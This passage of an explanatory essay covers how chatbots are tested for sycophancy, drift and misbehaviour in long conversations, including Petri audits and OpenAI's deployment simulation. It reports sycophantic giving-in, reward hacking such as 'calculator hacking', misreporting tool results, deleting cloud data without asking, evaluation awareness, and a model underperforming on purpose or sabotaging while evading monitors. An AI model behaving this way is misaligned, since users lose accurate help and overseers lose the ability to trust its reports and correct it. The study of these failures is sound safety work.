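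A model can also learn sycophancy from data that contains no obvious examples of it. For *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In pairs where only one answer endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred just 10.6 percent of the time. The model still became more sycophantic, perhaps because many examples each contributed slightly to the effect. Checking the training data for flattery therefore cannot replace testing the finished model.

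### Current tests of flattery

Most of the 2023 tests used one message or one challenge, but people often press a point for longer. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 test conversations of five turns each, in which a language model plays the user. In 390 of them, the simulated user seeks support for something the evidence does not justify. For example, a team lead might want the chatbot to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The other 110 test whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user is feeling. A second model scores each conversation for sycophancy and coldness.

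The eight current models tested were sycophantic in between 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 conversations. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4 percent. In 94 percent of the sycophantic conversations, the sycophantic passage came after the first reply, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed it.

These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and tried both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models. If the model failed only one version, they kept the version it failed. They also made the simulated users more persistent than the source material, which came from real forum questions.

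They then added a system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, but its rate of failing to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy fell to 3.1 percent, while its coldness rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have counted both changes as improvements and might then have received complaints about coldness, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. A third prompt, which asked for warmth as well as accuracy, cut Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 percent without making it colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

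Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tried much longer arguments. Their simulated user holds a mistaken belief, such as that traffic lights weigh the cars waiting at them, and argues for it until the chatbot states it as true or 25 turns have passed. The user never concedes and has to bring up something new each time. Half of the 200 starting questions assume a false fact and half assume a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had given in.

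| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 10 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 percent of conversations in which the model could not give the right answer to begin with.

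These totals can only rise with length, because a conversation counts as failed once the model gives in, so they don't by themselves show that models weaken as a conversation goes on. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in at about the same rate in the first five turns (25 of 100 false facts) as in the next five (20 of the remaining 75). Gemini got worse, giving in to 51 of 100 and then to 42 of the remaining 49. With either model, a five-turn test misses many failures that a 25-turn test would find.

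The simulated user also has to respond to the chatbot's replies. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted half of the false claims within five turns when the simulated user adapted its arguments, but only 20 percent when Tang and colleagues used prewritten challenges from an earlier benchmark, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025). Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the chatbot's position 44.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for appeals to logic.

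Tang and colleagues read the reasoning that some models write before answering. In 50 to 89 percent of the failures they examined, depending on the model and the type of question, this reasoning still contained the correct position even though the model gave in. A test of the model's knowledge would not have found this fault.

### Lost accuracy

To measure the effect of length alone, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only the number of turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* with 15 models and 600 tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while some of them melt, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. The short version gives all this in one message. In the long version, a simulated user first asks only how long until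 the boy is ready, then supplies the other facts one turn at a time.

Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39 percent lower on average in the long version. When Laban and colleagues gave the models the separate pieces of information as a list in one message, scores stayed at about 95 percent of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each task ten times. In the long version, the models' best scores fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between their best and worst scores more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A tester who tried each conversation once could easily see a good run and conclude that the model was fine.

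The models tended to guess a full answer too early and keep relying on that guess after the user supplied new facts. Repeating all the earlier facts in every message helped only a little. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the facts one at a time, 65.3 with the repetition, and 93.0 when it received them all at once.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the loss appeared as soon as the user spread the information over two turns, so Microsoft's five-turn limit would not have prevented this kind of fault.

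The models in this experiment are now old, but the problem persists. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds it in systems that look up documents before answering, although at least one of the models tested kept nearly all its accuracy. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and reports that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for the first question to 59.0 for later ones. This drop is harder to interpret because patients' follow-up questions may be more difficult.

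A chatbot that repeats its own early mistake resembles Bing Chat, with its repeated claims that the year was 2022. But Laban and colleagues scored only the quality of the answers, so their experiment cannot explain why Bing's replies also became abusive.

### Changed character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for changes of character inside three models whose internal workings are public: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a ghost, a bard and a consultant, and recorded the average activations (the patterns of numbers a model's network produces as it writes) for each one. They used the difference between the average for these characters and the average for the model's normal behavior as a helpful assistant to measure how far a model had moved from its usual character, and named this scale the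 Assistant Axis.

They next had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or asking philosophical questions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, regardless of which of three different models played the user.

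The topic of a conversation seems to have mattered more than its length. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale. Length can still matter, because what a person writes in the tenth message depends on the first nine. But the result suggests that testers looking for changes of character should choose their topics carefully as well as talk for longer.

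This may also help explain the Bing Chat conversations that did not fit Microsoft's account of long sessions. Lu and colleagues found that asking a model to reflect on itself was one of the things that moved it away from its usual character. The user who asked Bing to recall an earlier conversation sent only five messages, but they were about the chatbot's own memory. Gupta's quarrel in India began when she compared the chatbot to a robot. The argument about *Avatar* showtimes does not fit this pattern, and nobody has published similar measurements for the model behind Bing.

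A model can play another character, such as a bard, without being dangerous. To test how role-play relates to harmful behavior, Lu and colleagues assigned models a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. Models further from their usual character were more likely to comply, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The researchers also kept the activations in Qwen and Llama within their normal range. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that used a role to get around safety training, without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

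The researchers also replayed a few troubling conversations. In one, Qwen told a simulated user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers held the model's activations in range, it gave a more cautious answer to the same messages. These were selected examples. None of the three models was among the most capable available, so leading commercial chatbots may drift less or in other ways.

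### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules.

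Microsoft had published a similar warning two and a half years earlier, in February 2023, about long sessions with its own chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's model. OpenAI wrote only that it had learned of the weakness "over time". It may have known since Bing Chat and not found a fix, or it may have considered the problem Microsoft's, because Microsoft had reportedly skipped some of the training that OpenAI recommended. Either way, the industry had a public reason to test long conversations before millions of people began confiding in ChatGPT.

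Other developers also learned little from Microsoft's remedy. Ending every Bing session after five turns avoided the problem without requiring anyone to find out why longer conversations went wrong. OpenAI could not easily copy the limit, since many people use ChatGPT for long conversations. By August 2025, ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during very long sessions, and OpenAI had promised to make its safeguards more durable.

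The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that, after a later update, GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Even at that rate, up to one in 20 such conversations could still go wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further safety updates for cases in which the danger emerges gradually.

### Automated audits with simulated users

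Holding hundreds of long conversations by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have models do it. *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool for this that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. One model, the auditor, then plays the user over many turns and can simulate software tools. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for behavior such as deception, flattery and power-seeking.

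Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. The Decoder reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users worryingly often. Anthropic says the tool has been part of its checks on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A later version, Petri 2.0, has 362 scenarios. When Anthropic used it on Claude Mythos Preview, three models from different companies scored each conversation, according to an independent summary titled *Petri*. Using several judges reduces the risk that one model's biases will determine the result.

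In 2023, Microsoft simulated conversations with Bing Chat using templates that its experts wrote. An automated auditor, by contrast, can change direction when a reply looks odd, much as a human red teamer would.

The judges also make mistakes, and long conversations give them more opportunities. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, a judge checks every reply, and the conversation counts as a failure the first time the judge flags a reply as giving in. If the judge wrongly flagged one sound reply in 100, it would fail about 22 percent of 25-turn conversations in which the chatbot never gave in. That is slightly more than GPT-5.6 Terra's failure rate on stereotypes. To avoid false alarms, Tang and colleagues defined giving in strictly, and a person who labeled 100 replies agreed with the judge on 88. They don't report how many of the 12 disagreements were false alarms.

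Laban and colleagues inspected several hundred of their simulated conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5 percent. These errors put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2 percent of the conversations.

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns without conceding, losing their temper or leaving. Laban and colleagues simulated unusually helpful users, who stayed on the subject and supplied every necessary fact, so the researchers think real conversations probably go worse. Lu and colleagues had people check that their transcripts sounded natural, but recommended repeating the experiment with human users.

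The choice of model to simulate the user can also affect the result. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried three models in that role, sycophancy rates stayed much the same, but a stronger simulator exposed more coldness. An audit can therefore be useful for comparing two chatbots, or two versions of one, without predicting how often either will fail in public. A tested model may also behave better if it recognizes that the user is simulated.

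Researchers still have to decide what to test. Anthropic describes Petri as a way to explore hypotheses about a model's behavior, and the experiments in this section began with hypotheses suggested by earlier failures or research. The experiments show that researchers can deliberately produce flattery and changes of character with methods simple enough for any large developer to use, but they don't show that Microsoft's testers would have thought to try disputing the current year with its search chatbot.

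Automation makes that less of an obstacle, because a developer can test situations that nobody suspects will cause problems. Staff could not try every combination of habits, features and subjects by hand, but an automated auditor could try a few thousand chosen at random. GPT-4 could probably have played an annoyed customer in 2023. Such a sample might have revealed the quarrel over *Avatar* if the judge had been instructed to count insulting a customer as a fault.

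## Replaying real conversations before release

An automated auditor has to invent its users, but the developer of a popular chatbot already has millions of messages from real ones. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages that people sent to an older model. OpenAI uses the answers to predict how the new model will behave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method for general readers. Williams and colleagues, who developed it at OpenAI, give the details and most of the evidence.

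### One conversation, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a user asks ChatGPT for help with a resignation letter, then for a shorter version. In her third message, she writes that she has no other job lined up and asks whether she is being stupid. The model in use at the time asks about her savings, and the conversation continues for several more turns.

First, OpenAI's software removes identifying information from recent conversations and picks users' messages at random. If it picks a user's third message, it keeps the conversation through that message and deletes the old model's answer and everything after it.

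Second, the unreleased model answers the same message. Suppose it tells her that quitting is brave and that she will never regret it.

Third, an automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI does not yet track. The audit might report that the new model praised a risky decision without asking about money. If staff agree that this is a new kind of misbehavior, they add it to their list and write instructions for a grader, another model that checks answers for it.

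Fourth, the grader checks all the new answers. If it finds the fault in 40 of 100,000, OpenAI forecasts a rate of 40 per 100,000 turns after release. The company can consider this forecast when deciding whether to release the model.

Fifth, if OpenAI releases the model, the same grader checks real conversations with it. If it finds 50 cases in 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.25. Staff also repeat the search for new faults, in case the first audit missed any.

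With this method, testers don't have to guess what users will ask. OpenAI can cover more unusual requests by replaying more conversations, which mainly takes more computing power. Because the messages are chosen at random, some come from late in long conversations, which single-prompt tests leave out.

### What OpenAI tested

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and three of its successors. About 700,000 came from two weeks in March, soon after the release of GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The sample may therefore underrepresent the conversations people most wanted to keep private.

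For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, hate and help with violent crimes. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as making up facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. The list did not include sycophancy, but it had two similar categories, encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions.

OpenAI recorded its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on a public registry on March 6, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The later forecasts were a fair blind test, but they came too late to affect the release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues made all the forecasts in retrospect.

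### How good the forecasts were

The simplest question for a developer is whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI was already trying to answer it with difficult prompts from production traffic. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with those prompts on disallowed content across three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts did so 7 times.

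Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model gave a bad answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not show a difference between models. But in public use, extremist content rose from about 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 turns when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. The simulation's only miss was predicting that sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, when it rose by two-thirds.

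The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts was smaller when Williams and colleagues included cases where the rate had barely changed. The simulation was then right in 20 of 27 cases, and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

The simulation also predicts each fault's rate. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, but some faults are over a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knew roughly which ones were common could achieve a high correlation.

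A tougher test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The results did not support OpenAI's prediction on the registry that the simulation would do better.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter most. It was closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. This comparison favors the simulation, because assuming no change is certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group, and a developer cannot know before release which categories belong to it. But a developer who assumes that nothing will change never gets a warning, so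 even an imperfect forecast is useful.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
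| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In eight of the 20 categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of these, but in the opposite direction for harassment, made-up facts and calculator hacking. GPT-5.4 was forecast to make up facts half as often as GPT-5.2, but it did so more often. The forecast for emotional dependence, a fault related to GPT-4o's flattery, did not indicate that the rate would more than double.

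A developer can reduce such errors by simulating both models and comparing the results, because any fault in the simulation should affect both. OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way.

The forecasts from March 6, the only ones OpenAI made before the release, did not convincingly beat either alternative. The April forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts at first. Williams and colleagues then found an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. After they corrected it, the simulation was closer in six of nine categories. They published all three sets of results, including a second correction that also counted against their method.

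### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For example, if a user asks what 18 percent of $64 is, the model types the calculation into the browser tool, and the user may think the answer came from a source.

OpenAI calls this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high training score without doing what the developer wanted. Each case usually does little harm, but a model that misrepresents a sum may also misrepresent more important work.

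The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4. The rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and messages now matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors remained. They then compared simulations that used GPT-5.2's conversations with ones that used GPT-5.4's, and found that the change in users' messages mattered much less. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software and tools, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

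This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

OpenAI also uses calculator hacking as evidence that the method can find new faults. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect, the automated audit detected the behavior. They rightly describe this as limited evidence. It concerns a single, fairly common fault that the team already knew about. People who know what they are looking for may notice a line in an audit report that a busy tester would have skipped in November 2025.

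The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns. An audit of real conversations after the release found none. A fault at that rate would have produced about 20 examples among the 700,000 conversations, so the sample was large enough. But the conclusion depends on the audit noticing every kind of fault that appears at least ten times, and calculator hacking was almost the only evidence that it does.

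A developer can test that assumption by hiding a known problem from a monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes such a test of a related monitor, which rates the misbehavior of coding agents from 0 to 4. Staff removed the description of one known kind of misbehavior at a time from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the level 3 cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor could have detected a serious new fault that no one then reviewed.

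### Whether models recognize the replay

A model that recognizes it is being tested can pass the test and then misbehave in public. OpenAI says this evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own work and classify each as ordinary use or a test. It labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent in every group of traditional tests.

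Much of that gap is unsurprising. The traditional tests included competition mathematics and programming problems, and GPT-5.2 recognized them mainly by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people doing schoolwork or trying out the chatbot's abilities.

The model's written reasoning is stronger evidence. In tests designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.018 percent in real conversations and 0.007 percent in simulated ones. It also reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in more than 60 percent of the tests, but in about 0.1 percent of both real and simulated conversations.

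The experiment does not quite support OpenAI's conclusion that models don't seem able to tell simulated conversations from real ones, because nobody asked GPT-5.2 to compare the two directly. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations. A new model would read earlier replies that it had not written, and an unfamiliar style might reveal that the conversation is simulated.

### Replaying work that uses tools

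OpenAI did make a direct comparison for coding agents, whose work is much harder to replay. An agent may run hundreds of commands, edit files and contact online services. Letting an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

Instead of running the real tools, the replay uses another model to simulate them. When the agent asks to open a file or run a program, the simulator writes what the tool would probably have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex. The newer GPT-5.5 took over for the last turn. A judge model then saw the real and simulated endings side by side and had to identify the real one.

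With a basic simulator, the judge was right about 88 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. After that, the judge did no better than chance. But the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this kind of judge, so another kind might still have noticed a difference.

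The clearest practical success came with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation showed that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' work with an early version of Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on older conversations.

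OpenAI released Sol anyway because the misbehavior was still rare, and advised users to supervise its coding work. The simulation had correctly predicted a higher rate of misbehavior, but it could not show what rate was acceptable.

### WildChat and outside auditors

Outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's main study, because ChatGPT conversations are private. They can instead use WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators collected them by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

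Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models to forecast rates of behavior in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

These are good results for conversations that were two or three years old, but an auditor could not rely on any single forecast. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a similar analysis with five models, in which 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories that mostly concern tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. About two-thirds of the conversations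 in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting. WildChat is therefore a poor source of the long conversations in which some chatbots go wrong.

Replaying old conversations can reveal behavior that is new to a later model. Replaying WildChat produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in ChatGPT, even though the people who wrote those messages had never used GPT-5.1 and the older models' replies did not contain the fault.

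WildChat appeals to auditors mainly because they can give the same ordinary messages to models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 graded 10,000 replies from each and flagged any it rated as misaligned. Eleven of the models had also appeared in an earlier comparison using Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two comparisons ranked them almost identically.

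Sheahan and Carroll were surprised that the two rankings agreed, because Petri tests for serious misbehavior in invented situations, while WildChat consists largely of brief, everyday requests. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well in dangerous ones. Or both rankings may reflect common faults such as made-up facts, in which case neither is much evidence about rare, serious faults.

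The judge may also have favored other OpenAI models, a problem that Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework". Replacing it with another OpenAI model, o3, hardly changed the order. The order is therefore probably not due to a quirk of one judge, but both judges could share a bias toward OpenAI's style and rules.

Auditors usually cannot use a model until its public release, so they need early access from the developer to predict anything. They also need the developer's private figures to check whether their forecasts were right.

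### What past conversations leave out

A company launching its first chatbot has no conversations to replay. An established product has a smaller version of this problem whenever it gains an important new feature, because old messages contain no requests that use it. OpenAI tested successive versions of one product over a few months, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

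The researchers drew messages from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent messages might have worked better. The rate of a fault often varied more from week to week with the same model than it did between one model and the next, so a forecast can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

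The simulation also produces only one new reply per conversation, so the woman with the resignation letter cannot respond to the new model's advice. If a new model is slightly too flattering, its first compliment may encourage the user to say something more extravagant, which it then praises too. This escalation never begins in the simulation because the older and perhaps more sensible model wrote all the earlier replies.

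OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. Extra turns may not help with most of the 20 categories, because a grader can usually recognize them in a single reply. The result is less reassuring about faults that build up gradually. To test for those, a developer needs simulated users who can respond to the chatbot.

OpenAI says its experiments also could not measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which is consistent with the rule of three. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces, but OpenAI still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for very rare faults.

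### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Many of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI counts a statement as a made-up fact only if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a later model stopped writing down its doubts, the measured rate would fall even if the model deceived users just as often.

When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders in the WildChat test, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty.

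This weakness became more serious in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's monitors. The company called the change "a substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

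The same safety overview reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. Astra may well have behaved better, since it also did better than Sol on other alignment tests. But OpenAI said it identified misbehavior in a similar simulation with Sol by judging the model's reasoning. If it did the same with Astra, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less about what it was doing. Reviewers could check this by judging a sample of each model's tasks using only the commands it ran and the files it changed.

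The problem may grow as developers change how models work. Fortune (2026) reports that looped transformers, a design technique used in Astra, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

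### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI's employees invented deployment simulation, chose the categories, ran the graders and reported the results, so the evidence for the method comes from people with an interest in its success. The public registry and the published corrections make that evidence more credible, but outsiders cannot examine the conversations or check the graders' decisions.

The same graders score both the simulated and the real conversations, so a forecast can look accurate even if they miss most of the misbehavior. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies reinforce a user's delusions, and the grader detects only ten. It will probably find about ten in the simulation and ten after release, and the forecast will look perfect. An accurate forecast shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the graders can detect misbehavior. To check the graders, people have to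 read a sample of the conversations, including many that the graders passed.

OpenAI has also not completed the last step, comparing its forecasts with what happened after release, for every model. In April 2026, the GPT-5.5 system card called the method "still experimental" and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not make a fair comparison for GPT-5.5. It said it would prioritize the comparison for future models. For now, GPT-5.4 remains the main blind test of the method on ChatGPT conversations.
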